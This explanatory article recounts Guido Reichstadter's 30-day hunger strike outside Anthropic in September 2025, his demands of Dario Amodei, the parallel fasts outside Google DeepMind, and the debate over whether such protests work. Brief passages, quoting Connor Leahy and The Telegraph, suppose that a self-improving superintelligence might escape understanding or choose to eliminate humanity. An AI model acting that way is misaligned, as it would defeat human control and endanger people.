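# Guido Reichstadter's September 2025 hunger strike outside Anthropic and its demand of Dario Amodei

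## What happened outside Anthropic's office?

In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went 30 days without food outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, a leading AI company. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing superintelligence and work for a worldwide stop, or to explain his refusal in person. Amodei did not respond. Two other men fasted for part of the same month outside the London office of Google DeepMind, a rival AI developer.

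### Anthropic and the AI race

Amodei and other former executives of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic sells the Claude family of AI models and says it emphasizes safety research alongside its commercial products. Like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it works on frontier AI, building the most capable models of the day and then their successors.

That work is heading toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that equals or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people at nearly everything, including science and military strategy. Reichstadter wanted to end the AI race, the competition among companies and countries to be the first to build ever more capable general AI.

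The worry starts with how developers make AI models. Connor Leahy of the advocacy group ControlAI gave the usual explanation in *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, an August 2026 interview with Democracy Now!. Engineers grow a model rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software. A neural network takes in huge amounts of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers until its output is useful. Nobody really understands what those numbers mean, so the people who build a model can't simply look inside it to check what it will do. Leahy also said that once a model can do the work of the best AI engineers, a company can set a million copies to building the next model, day and night, and then set that model to building the one after. Leahy campaigns to make creating superintelligence a crime, and his is the starkest version of the case. Experts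 disagree about which disasters are plausible and how likely they are, as Morgan (2026) notes in an UnHerd profile of Reichstadter.

### Reichstadter's record as a protester

Reichstadter was 45 at the time of the strike and had once run a jewelry business in Florida. In April 2022 he fasted for 14 days outside the offices of Daniella Levine Cava, the mayor of Miami-Dade County, to demand that she declare a climate emergency. As in the later strike at Anthropic, he sat outside one person's workplace and directed his demand at that person. In June 2022, after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, which had guaranteed a right to abortion across the United States, he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington and told viewers in a video from there that "civil resistance works."

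He told Morgan that he had first thought about the dangers of very powerful AI in college, and that the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 made them concrete for him. His way into organized protest was Pause AI, which campaigns by lawful means for a halt to what it calls dangerous frontier AI. There he met Sam Kirchner. Both men favored civil disobedience, meaning that they would break the law openly and accept arrest, and Pause AI forbids that. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organization Pause AI US, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, a report for Fortune. In 2024 the pair founded Stop AI, a Bay Area group that uses nonviolent civil disobedience to seek a permanent ban on AGI and superintelligence. (One account, by Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, has Reichstadter moving to the city in 2022 to warn people about AI. Morgan gives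 2024, after he met Kirchner through Pause AI, and since Pause AI did not exist until May 2023 the later date is easier to believe.)

OpenAI was Stop AI's first target. According to a Stop AI event page, Reichstadter and Kirchner faced trial for blocking the road outside one OpenAI office on September 12, 2024, and the entrance to another on September 24 and October 21. A fellow organizer had described the plan in advance in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. Members would block the gate, accept arrest, and return to block it again after their release, until a court held them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, the defense that a person may break the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm.

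The best-documented blockade took place on February 22, 2025, when Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the handles of OpenAI's front doors and sat down with others in front of it. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, so the chain probably kept few employees out. Police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. They stayed, and officers cited them and cut the chain.

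Prosecutors charged Reichstadter, Kirchner and a third member, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, with trespassing and other misdemeanors. A jury convicted Kaufmyn in June 2026, and she received 14 days in jail, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. When she was sentenced, she was the only Stop AI member to have stood trial in San Francisco. Reichstadter's trial was postponed from November 21, 2025 to December 5, as Levy (2025) reported for the radio station KALW, and then to January 29, 2026. He was still waiting for trial in late February, and no outcome has been reported in his case.

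Accounts differ on whether Reichstadter still belonged to Stop AI when he began his hunger strike outside Anthropic. Morgan writes that he left amid internal disputes in August 2025, just before the fast. In April 2026, Stop AI posted that it had removed both him and Kirchner during 2025. The group had reason to stress its distance from its founders then. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another member in November 2025, reportedly talked of abandoning nonviolence, and disappeared. Four days before the post, someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Goldman does not connect Reichstadter with either event, and Stop AI says the firebombing suspect was never a member.

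Reporters still treated Reichstadter as a member of Stop AI. KQED did so in December 2025, and in 2026 Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* described him as "currently affiliated". They had reason to, since he shared a court case with the group and spoke at its press conferences. But he and Stop AI seem to agree that his membership ended in 2025, though they differ on who ended it. The August date for the split comes from a writer who asked about his history while hiking with him. The fast was probably the independent project of a Stop AI founder who had just fallen out with the group but kept his friends there.

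### The month on Howard Street

Reichstadter ate chicken and pasta on the evening of Sunday, August 31. The next day he set up a folding chair and an A-frame chalkboard near an entrance to Anthropic's ten-story building on Howard Street. He had written "Hunger Strike Day 1, Anthropic: Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" on the board. He gave the lobby security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting.

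Two days later he explained himself on X. He called on Anthropic's management, directors and employees to stop what they were doing, and added, "Let us act as if this emergency is real." Wilkins reported in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters* that Reichstadter also posted a statement to LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

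Reports differ by a day on when the hunger strike began. Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*, a repost of an SFGATE story, gives Tuesday, September 9 as the eighth day. Zhou describes Reichstadter on the ninth day and prints a photograph from September 10. Both counts point to a start on September 2. However, The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to AI* and Morgan both place him there on September 1, which was his first day without food after the meal on August 31. The lower count could come from counting only completed days, or from copying a chalkboard that had not yet been updated that day. September 1 was the Labor Day holiday, so September 2 was the first ordinary working day on which Anthropic's staff could have walked past him.

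He consumed no calories, only water, vitamins and electrolytes, which are salts such as sodium and potassium that the heart and nerves need. After a few days without food, the body has used up most of its stored sugar and burns fat instead, a process called ketosis. By day nine he was well into ketosis, Futurism reported, and he described himself as "holding up okay". Around the same time, the SFGATE reporter found him hunched in a rollator, a wheeled walking frame with a seat. He kept the chalkboard beside him and changed the number on it as the days went by. Other signs around him carried warnings about AI.

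Reporters recorded little contact between Reichstadter and people in the building. A guard took his letter, and a construction worker employed there gave him a bottle of water. His intended audience included Anthropic's staff. In mid-September he retold the story of Sodom, in which Abraham bargains God into agreeing to spare the city for the sake of ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

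Some supporters visited Reichstadter. On Friday, September 12, The San Francisco Standard found him with Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who had met him about three months earlier at a protest against the Trump administration's immigration policies. She was considering a fast herself. She worried about AI's effects on jobs and data privacy and about the energy that data centers use, while he talked about companies "running into a minefield" as they raced to build AGI.

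### The fasts in London

Within days of the start of Reichstadter's strike, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, with his own demand for that company. "I am here in support of Guido Reichstadter," he wrote in his opening statement, published as *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Denys Sheremet fasted beside him, and another protester began fasting in India.

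Trazzi lasted about a week. On Thursday, September 11, he announced on X that he had fainted and that two doctors had recommended he stop. Sheremet planned to continue. That Saturday, he and Reichstadter spoke by video call while a reporter from The San Francisco Standard listened. Reichstadter, then on his thirteenth day, advised Sheremet, who had started fasting later, on what to take and how to keep going. He also told the story of Sodom during the call.

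### Anthropic's silence and the end of the strike

Anthropic had not publicly responded when The San Francisco Standard reported on the protest after two weeks. Morgan wrote the following February that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had answered the strikers. When Kaufmyn's trial opened later in 2026, Gazetteer SF described 30 days with no response from Amodei. None of the three reports quotes a refusal or a "no comment" from the company.

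We can therefore only guess at the reason, and people outside the office could not have told the possibilities apart. A company has an obvious motive not to grant a meeting in response to a hunger strike, because others would probably try the same thing. A chief executive who came down to the street would also have had to defend his life's work to a man in visible physical decline, probably with cameras present. Anthropic may also have judged that the protest would pass.

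Reichstadter had said he would continue until Amodei agreed to meet him, but he stopped after 30 days without a meeting. He most likely stopped on Wednesday, October 1, which is 30 full days after the morning of September 1 and also the 30th day if September 2 is counted as day 1. The 30th day would be Tuesday, September 30 only if September 1 is counted as day 1, following a strict reading of his first chalkboard.

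Reichstadter marked the end of his hunger strike with a statement on X. For a month he had directed his protest at Anthropic and its CEO, Dario Amodei. In the statement, he denounced a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race" and also accused "corrupt and inept governments" of aiding and protecting it.

Reichstadter told Gazetteer SF in 2026 that he had ended the strike because his "body was beginning to shut down". He gave this explanation months afterward, and no doctor's account of his condition has appeared alongside it. It is plausible for someone who had eaten nothing for a month, and it is consistent with the angry statement, since his health could have forced him to stop even if he still wanted the last word to be about AI.

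On December 3, Reichstadter announced on X that he would continue to protest against OpenAI. The next day, police arrested him outside its San Francisco headquarters for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay off the premises. KQED reported that he was in the county jail without bond as of that Friday.

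## What did Reichstadter ask of Dario Amodei, and why Amodei?

Reichstadter handwrote a letter to Amodei demanding that he stop or explain himself in person. He also published a statement addressed to the whole company, in which he asked for more but did not mention a meeting.

### The letter and the public statement

Reichstadter described the letter to several reporters. According to Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025), he asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and "to do everything in his power to stop the race", and told him he would wait outside the office for an answer. He told Zhou that he had also asked Amodei, if unwilling to stop, to meet him "face-to-face as a human being" and explain why Amodei felt he had the right to put society in danger.

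Business Insider reported that Reichstadter delivered the letter to Amodei's desk. But he told The San Francisco Standard that he left it with the lobby guard, in which case Amodei may never have read it.

In the public statement, Reichstadter asked Anthropic's management, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions", repair the harm AI had already done, do everything in their power to stop the race, and make sure that society knew how much danger it was in. He also appealed to anyone who understood the risk to speak up. Addressing directors and employees as well as Amodei makes sense, because a chief executive would need the directors' support to give up the company's main line of work, and the employees could refuse to do that work whatever he decided.

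Of Reichstadter's requests, the one to warn the public is the one Amodei could most plausibly claim to have partly met. In May 2025 Amodei had said that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He later told Axios that AI's producers had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming." Reichstadter told Zhou that Anthropic was failing in its duty to make sure people understood the risk. A warning about job losses did not address his main concern, which was extinction.

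### Three demands of very different sizes

By mid-September, Reichstadter was giving reporters a shorter list of demands. He told The San Francisco Standard that Anthropic should stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also said Amodei should explain why he believed he had the right to risk human lives.

To meet the first demand, Anthropic would have had to end frontier development even if its rivals continued. Reichstadter did not object to all AI. "I think great things could be done with very limited systems," he told Business Insider. Anthropic could presumably have survived by making narrow tools, but it would have had to stop training more capable successors to Claude shortly after raising about $13 billion to develop AI further. He did not specify whether it could have kept selling its existing models.

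Better safety tests would not have satisfied Reichstadter either. In the interview *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, he explained that Stop AI considers superintelligence too dangerous ever to build, while Pause AI would allow it once developers could build it safely. He wanted development to stop immediately because he thought nobody could see the dangerous moment coming. He told Zhou that the decisive breakthrough might already be "sitting in the minds of one of these engineers." If he was right, a company that plans to stop when its models become dangerous may recognize the danger too late.

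Reichstadter's second demand was for an effort to get the superpowers to agree to prohibit advanced AI. He admitted to Zhou that nobody knew how long that would take. Anthropic could not have delivered such a treaty, but it could have paid for a campaign, sent its executives to argue for the treaty, and told governments plainly that it wanted them to stop it along with everyone else. He never said how much of this would be enough, so the company could have started within a week but would have had no way to show that it had finished.

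Reichstadter's demand also differed from what Trazzi asked of Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted a public promise to stop if all the other major developers stopped too. Reichstadter did not make Anthropic's stop depend on anyone else's, although the San Francisco Standard described the two men as asking for the same thing.

Amodei could have met the third demand in an afternoon. It required no change in what Anthropic built, and Reichstadter did not say that the explanation had to convince him. Asking by what right Amodei risked other people's lives presupposed that he was risking them, but he could have disputed that at the meeting. A conversation would have set a precedent for other protesters, but it was still a far smaller request than abandoning frontier AI.

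### What would have ended the strike?

Reporters differed on what Reichstadter was waiting for. Business Insider wrote that he would stay until the company responded to his concerns, while The San Francisco Standard wrote that he would stay until Amodei agreed to meet him. Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, wrote that he would continue until Amodei acknowledged him. A two-line email from Anthropic would have met the condition Business Insider reported, and perhaps the one Wilkins reported, but not the one in the Standard.

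Reichstadter's quoted words are a better guide to his demand than the paraphrases. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he told Wilkins, and he said that Amodei owed him the explanation "to my face". The same two alternatives appear in Briefly. So the minimum he wanted was probably a meeting at which Amodei gave his reasons. Still, someone at Anthropic who followed the press coverage could have been unsure what the company needed to do.

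A later hunger striker set clearer terms for stopping. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reported that Elliot Callender began a strike outside Anthropic in November 2026 with a list of eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them was met.

### Why Reichstadter chose Amodei

Reichstadter chose Amodei mainly because Amodei had already admitted the danger. "This company is building technology that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk," he told The San Francisco Standard.

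One reason was an estimate Amodei gave in a 2023 interview, when he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at between 10 and 25 percent. The estimate covered people and countries misusing AI, and conflict over it, as well as AI systems going wrong by themselves, so it was not the chance that AI kills everyone. Amodei also stressed the 75 to 90 percent chance that things go well. But few industries have a leading executive who gives odds like these for a disaster caused by the industry's own product.

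The other was Amodei's signature on the Statement on AI Risk of May 2023, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is weaker evidence for choosing him in particular, because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it too (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). The statement also doesn't commit anyone to stop building AI.

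Reichstadter also believed that no AI chief executive had ever had to answer in person to someone whose life he was putting at risk, which helps explain why he insisted on a meeting when Amodei's views were already widely available. He saw himself as a potential victim to whom Amodei owed an answer. He also held Amodei to a standard he applied to himself. "I can't live with myself if I let the society sleepwalk into disaster," he said in *Day 16 Hunger Strike*.

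Benjamin Mann, an Anthropic cofounder, had predicted AGI as early as 2027 or 2028, followed by unemployment of at least 20 percent. From the outside, Anthropic still looked like a strange choice. Wilkins pointed out that Amodei had dismissed AGI as a "marketing term" and had a reputation as the responsible adult of the industry. But we can't infer much about what Anthropic was building from Amodei's dislike of the term.

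### Why Anthropic rather than OpenAI?

Trazzi gave a more tactical defense of the choice in an online discussion a few hours before he started his own fast. He thought Anthropic was easier to influence, though he granted that it was the more safety-conscious company and that, at first glance, it would make more sense to protest against the most reckless one.

Many Anthropic employees cared about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would set off more argument inside the company than he would elsewhere. Trazzi believed that such employees had already influenced Anthropic once, over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He also thought Reichstadter had a much better chance of meeting Anthropic's leaders than OpenAI's. Amodei had said publicly that he had done more than other chief executives to talk about the risks,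 and would look inconsistent if he treated Reichstadter badly. OpenAI had already dealt with Stop AI's blockades and would probably have removed Reichstadter sooner. Trazzi expected a strike at one company to lead to strikes at others, and he soon began one himself.

These are sensible reasons for picking a target, though the prediction about a meeting turned out to be wrong. But if protesters go to the executive who speaks most openly about the danger, other executives learn that it is safer to say nothing. Reichstadter's choice of target made it a little riskier for companies to warn the public, which is what he wanted them to do.

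### Anthropic's case for building frontier AI

*Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 essay by Anthropic, explains why a safety-focused company would build dangerous technology. It argues that some of the worst problems may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study them, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic acknowledged that its work might speed up the AI race and said it tried to avoid this.

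Anthropic also wrote in the essay that if nobody can make advanced AI safe, its job would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent dangerous systems from being built. Reichstadter thought the time to sound the alarm had already come. His disagreement with Anthropic was largely about how much evidence that should require.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also argued that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He expects enormous benefits too, and Wilkins mentions Amodei's hopes that AI will relieve mass poverty and cure most mental illness. If those hopes are realistic, a long delay would harm the people AI could have helped sooner.

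The overall case is that powerful AI is coming anyway and that it is better for careful people to be among those building it. Reichstadter called responsible custodianship "a myth". He told Wilkins that none of the companies had "any practical roadmap for how to control that power once they build it." Whether a superintelligence's owner is careful matters much less if nobody knows how to control it.

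Others in the AI safety movement have made similar objections. In the forum discussion *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, one commenter argued that if alignment (getting an AI system to reliably do what people intend) is very hard, Anthropic's models are as likely to kill everyone as any other company's. Another worried that even the impression of a strong new Anthropic model would push competitors to race faster. According to the critical essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, the company has moved from cautious internal research toward commercial work for Amazon and the military. Anthropic can reply, correctly, that it needs revenue to stay at the frontier, but that doesn't show it has kept its original reasons for being there.

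### Does admitting a risk create a duty to stop?

Reichstadter argues that Amodei must stop building AI because Amodei says it might cause a catastrophe. The argument has a gap, because Amodei's estimate of that risk covers AI development worldwide, not the risk that Anthropic adds.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent with Anthropic in the race. If Anthropic stopped unilaterally, the chance might rise to 22 percent because the remaining companies would be more careless, or fall to 18 percent because the race would slow down. Amodei could honestly give the same 20 percent estimate in either case, so we can't tell from his admission whether a unilateral stop would make everyone safer.

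Nobody has measured that difference well. Anthropic's safety research and its influence on other companies push it in one direction, while the extra competition, money and talent the company brings to the race push it in the other. Anthropic also has billions of dollars at stake, which is a reason to be suspicious when it concludes in its own favor.

The numbers also may not settle the matter. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who hates chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Anthropic's position is weaker than George's in one respect, because George would keep the zealot out by taking the job, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind stayed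 in the race after Anthropic entered. Anthropic therefore has to show that it makes them behave better or that its research outweighs the added competition.

The admission alone does not prove that Amodei had to stop, but it puts the burden of proof on him, because the people who bear the risk never agreed to it. That greatly strengthens the case for a duty to explain, and the duty holds even if Anthropic is making the world safer. Amodei had come close to accepting this duty when he spoke of an obligation to be honest.

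It is harder to show that Amodei owed the explanation to Reichstadter in person. Billions of people could make the same claim, and a chief executive can answer them only in public. Amodei does sometimes answer critics that way. In August 2026 he wrote a long post on X defending how Anthropic talks about AI's risks, after the investor Gavin Baker commented on the company on a podcast, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). But his essays mostly explain why he thinks it is wise for Anthropic to build frontier AI. Even a good argument that the risk is worth taking doesn't answer Reichstadter's question about what gives Amodei the right to make that decision for everyone else.

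## Did the hunger strike have any effect?

Anthropic gave Reichstadter nothing he asked for. His hunger strike drew press coverage in several countries and led other people to start public hunger strikes. It is much harder to tell whether his strike influenced anyone who builds AI, and almost all the evidence comes from the London strikers.

### Concessions from Anthropic

Anthropic continued to build frontier models. Its 2026 prospectus for investors warned that AI could end humanity, according to TechSpot. But companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose serious risks, so the hunger strike isn't needed to explain the warning.

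Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate who shares the strikers' fear of extinction, predicted during the fasts that they would fail. In a forum discussion in September 2025, he wrote that he deeply respected the strikers' courage but wished they hadn't started. He thought a hunger strike could be very powerful if it had a just demand, a target who would either give in or look like a villain, a wise strategy, and a group of supporters, but he didn't think these strikes met those conditions.

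The strike's main problem was its demand. Samin saw no realistic chance that an AI company would give up its work because a few outsiders had stopped eating. He also argued that refusing a demand makes the target look bad only if the public already sees the demand as legitimate. Most people who walked down Howard Street had probably never heard the case for halting frontier AI, so they would have seen Anthropic as a company ignoring a strange request.

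Samin had talked to Reichstadter before the strike and came away thinking that Reichstadter had no reasonable theory of change, or explanation of how his action would achieve its goal. He believed Reichstadter was fasting because it seemed like the right thing to do in an emergency, and called this "vibe-protesting". That is a little unfair, because Reichstadter told Wilkins he also wanted to mobilize other critics of the AI companies, which could work even if Amodei never came down to meet him.

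Trazzi replied to Samin from outside Google DeepMind that he thought most of the criticism applied to Reichstadter's strike and not to his own, and Samin agreed. Trazzi was asking DeepMind only to pledge to stop if the others did. One commenter who was skeptical of the hunger strikes called this a very smart demand, because DeepMind could grant it while giving up almost nothing. DeepMind didn't grant it, but Trazzi fasted for only about a week, so his strike was a weak test of whether an easier demand works better.

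### What research on hunger strikes suggests

*Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008) is the broadest comparison. It examines who went on hunger strike, where, when and why, using cases from 1906 to 2004 drawn from the New York Times, The Economist and the news archive Keesing's Worldwide. Most of the strikes were small and brief, and the researchers call them "relatively successful tactics against the state". People with little power tended to use them when they had few other political openings. The strikes also mattered because they could bring third parties into the dispute.

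This finding is less encouraging for Reichstadter than for hunger strikers in general. International newspapers are more likely to report strikes that grow, succeed or end in a death, so the cases probably leave out many people who fasted and got nothing. The finding also concerns strikes against states. A government that imprisons a hunger striker is responsible for keeping him alive, and it can often offer a modest concession, such as better conditions. Anthropic had no such responsibility for Reichstadter, who could leave whenever he liked, and he wanted it to give up its main line of work.

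Reichstadter would have settled for a meeting, however, which was a small concession. Anthropic's failure to grant one is stronger evidence against the tactic than its failure to stop building AI, which was never a realistic outcome.

Scanlan and colleagues connect hunger strikes with "political jiu-jitsu", the political scientist Gene Sharp's term for protest that turns an opponent's harshness against it. British prisons force-fed hunger-striking suffragettes, for example, and the cruelty won the women sympathy. Anthropic did not interfere with Reichstadter on the sidewalk. One participant in the forum discussion noted that chief executives who won't comment on a hunger strike look unempathetic, which is true but a much milder charge than cruelty.

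Activists have used fasting against a company before. In 2013 the Earth Quaker Action Team held a 40-day fast against PNC Bank over mountaintop removal coal mining, according to Waging Nonviolence (2013). The group encouraged members to fast for a day, so the protest could last for weeks with little danger to anyone. PNC restricted its lending to that kind of mining in 2015, but the fast was one small part of a campaign that ran for years, and the bank could drop one type of loan without giving up its main business.

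*Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (Waging Nonviolence, 2013) describes an older Irish custom that is closer to what Reichstadter was doing. A person with a grievance would "fast on" a debtor, who bore the responsibility if the faster died. Reichstadter likewise said that Amodei owed him something. But fasting on a debtor puts pressure on him only if other people agree that he has a debt, which is Samin's point about legitimacy.

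The same article traces the 1981 strike by Irish nationalist prisoners to this custom. Ten men died, and the others called off the strike without winning concessions from the British government. Recruitment to the Irish Republican Army (IRA) then rose, and the international press became much more supportive. So a hunger strike can strengthen a movement even if its demands aren't met. This precedent is awkward for people committed to nonviolence, because the recruits joined an armed group and the gains came after deaths.

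### Press coverage

The hunger strike got a lot of press attention for a protest by one man in San Francisco and two in London. Wilkins wrote about Reichstadter for Futurism on the third day, and Business Insider followed around September 8. SFGATE sent a reporter on September 9, and Futurism published an interview with Reichstadter on day nine. The San Francisco Standard's article appeared on September 14 and Zhou's, for The Epoch Times, on September 15. The Verge also ran a story that month, and The Telegraph mentioned the San Francisco strike in its coverage of the London one. Trazzi also lists Sky News.

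There was less original reporting than the number of headlines suggests. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*, by midian182 at TechSpot, relied on Business Insider's interview with Reichstadter. The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development* seems to have drawn on the interview too, since it repeats Business Insider's figure of 15 days for Reichstadter's 2022 fast in Miami, while other reporters give 14.

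Samin worried less about the amount of attention than about what people would learn from it. He argued that a hunger strike shows how strongly someone believes something but doesn't explain why the belief is correct. He wanted the public to hear that scientists think AI might literally kill everyone, and why they think so. Without those reasons, he thought, a fast was more likely to marginalize the cause than to bring it into the mainstream.

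The coverage partly supports his view. Business Insider quoted Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, saying that many people at big companies were "downplaying the risk publicly". The San Francisco Standard also cited Hinton, as well as the extinction statement that Amodei had signed. Both articles told readers that eminent people were frightened, but neither explained how a very capable AI system might kill anyone. Much of the Standard's article was about the video call between the strikers.

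Wilkins's first article may even have made readers more skeptical. Wilkins quoted Reichstadter's statement at length, then wrote that scholars consider AGI decades away, if it ever comes, and regard talk of a race as a way for tech companies to keep investors interested and scare regulators. He then turned to a different group, StopGenAI, and to lost jobs. Wilkins's day-nine interview was much better for Reichstadter, who argued in it that systems beyond human ability in every important respect are "an entirely new class of danger" and, at the end, proposed locking the companies' doors shut.

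The London fast offered the most direct chance to explain the risk. In a first-person Business Insider essay based on an interview, *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), Trazzi described his fear that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearing dangerous capabilities. The Telegraph's headline mocked the strikers as "Anti-AI Doom Prophets", but its reporter Matthew Field wrote that some people fear a self-improving superintelligence could choose to eliminate humanity. ArnoldIT's *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025) quotes the passage.

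Defenders of the strikes in the forum discussion judged them by a lower standard. One wrote that extinction risk needed to enter the Overton window, the range of ideas the public will take seriously, and that getting attention was a reasonable way to do it. Another suggested asking only whether the attention was generally positive and whether the protesters were lying or breaking the law. The strike did well by that test, since fasting on a sidewalk is legal and most reporters treated Reichstadter with respect.

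Reichstadter probably didn't move the Overton window much, though. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the extinction statement more than two years earlier, and no poll measured what people thought before and after the fast. Samin had said he would somewhat change his mind if any of the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message, but there is no sign that any did.

In April 2026, Fortune mentioned the strike in Goldman's report on the anti-AI groups facing questions after the attack on Sam Altman's home. The mention was only part of a sentence, near the account of Kirchner's disappearance. Samin would not have wanted the cause to be associated with such events. However, Reichstadter would probably have appeared in the report even if he had never fasted, because he had founded Stop AI with Kirchner.

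### AI company employees

No Anthropic employee is known to have changed jobs or spoken out because of Reichstadter. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned and told colleagues in an open letter that "the world is in peril". But his letter was about a whole series of crises, and Morgan, who quotes it in a profile of Reichstadter, doesn't link the resignation to the hunger strike.

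Trazzi reported more success in London. He said that employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony were among the people who offered him support in the street. He also said on X that he had talked with two sympathetic DeepMind employees and with David Silver, one of the lab's best-known researchers, who was vaguely sympathetic. Neither Silver nor the others have given their side of these conversations.

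One commenter found this more than he had expected and became more favorable to the strike. A critic replied that some people at DeepMind already thought catastrophe extremely likely, so their sympathy didn't show that Trazzi had changed anyone's mind. The critic thought the test was whether they would do anything differently, but conceded that the fast might give them an excuse to raise the subject with colleagues. That would be a benefit, though outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

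Trazzi had offered to revisit the argument with Samin at the end of the year. A few months after the fast, he released a 22-minute documentary about it and called the film his best follow-up to Samin's criticism. In the announcement, he again mentioned internal support at DeepMind and listed the press coverage. Trazzi had told Samin during the fast that he was confident it was doing good. His film is the strikers' own assessment and offers little evidence of what DeepMind's staff did afterward.

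### The strikers who followed

The evidence that Reichstadter inspired other protesters is much better. Trazzi wrote that he didn't think he would have been outside DeepMind without Reichstadter's example. Reichstadter told Wilkins that he and Trazzi had not coordinated the protests beforehand. Sheremet then flew from Amsterdam to join Trazzi.

Trazzi had expected this. An acquaintance who tried to talk him out of the strike summarized his reasoning as "If I do this, other people might". The acquaintance thought this wouldn't work, because DeepMind could ignore Trazzi if he wasn't willing to die, and if he was, he would give up everything he could do for the cause by staying alive. Sheremet planned to fast for one to three weeks, so he wasn't threatening to die either. More fasts like his would attract publicity without giving the strikers any more leverage.

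Few people followed them at first. Morgan found Reichstadter acting independently in early 2026 and looking for "a viable coalition of individuals who are willing to push back". On November 23, 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates from his hunger strike outside Anthropic. He was protesting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Davis (2026) reported in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that Sky Parker joined him for a planned four days, and that several supporters sat with Callender around a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Callender was on day ten on December 2.

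Callender had demonstrated against both Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in 2026 and might have gone on hunger strike anyway. Still, the use of the same tactic outside the same company suggests that Reichstadter's example had some influence. Callender also demanded a warning on all Anthropic's products under the heading "AI might kill everyone", which Anthropic could add by itself without giving up its business. Apart from the meeting, nothing Reichstadter asked for came as close to Samin's standard. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment.

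Even counting Callender's supporters, very few people are willing to do this. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, describes a gap between how urgent the danger is, according to AI safety advocates, and how open they are to drastic measures. Some of them firmly oppose this one.

### Risking one's life

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, wrote that Reichstadter's fast seemed closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest. The commenter reasoned that a hunger strike can work by forcing the target to act or by attracting public attention, but that this one plainly wouldn't force Anthropic to act and that only people already worried about AI were likely to notice it. In the commenter's view, the strike would therefore only harm Reichstadter and anyone who copied him to win that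 group's approval. The commenter reported the post about the strike to the moderators.

The general press covered the strike, so the prediction about attention was wrong. Others did imitate Reichstadter, as predicted, but whether they were harming themselves or protesting is disputed.

Another forum member objected that effective altruists are far too quick to dismiss protest. This person had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90 percent confident that they work, but was very uncertain about hunger strikes because they differ from mass marches. The objection was more an argument for keeping an open mind than a defense of Reichstadter.

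Samin objected that the movement doesn't need martyrs. He said he would accept death for a small chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, but that most people who think they face such a choice are mistaken and can do more by eating, sleeping and thinking clearly. One reply called the math trivial, since a single life is worth giving up for even a fairly small reduction in the risk of extinction. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the death would reduce the risk, which Samin denied. Another commenter wanted a firm rule against martyrdom because so many people had uselessly martyred themselves for causes, and because suicidal people might use the cause to justify dying.

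None of the strikers announced that he meant to die. Trazzi said medics near his protest were willing to help in an emergency, and he stopped on doctors' advice after fainting. Callender set health limits in advance and promised to quit if he reached them. Reichstadter set no end date and, by his own account, continued until his body was starting to fail.

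## Should the demand have gone to governments instead?

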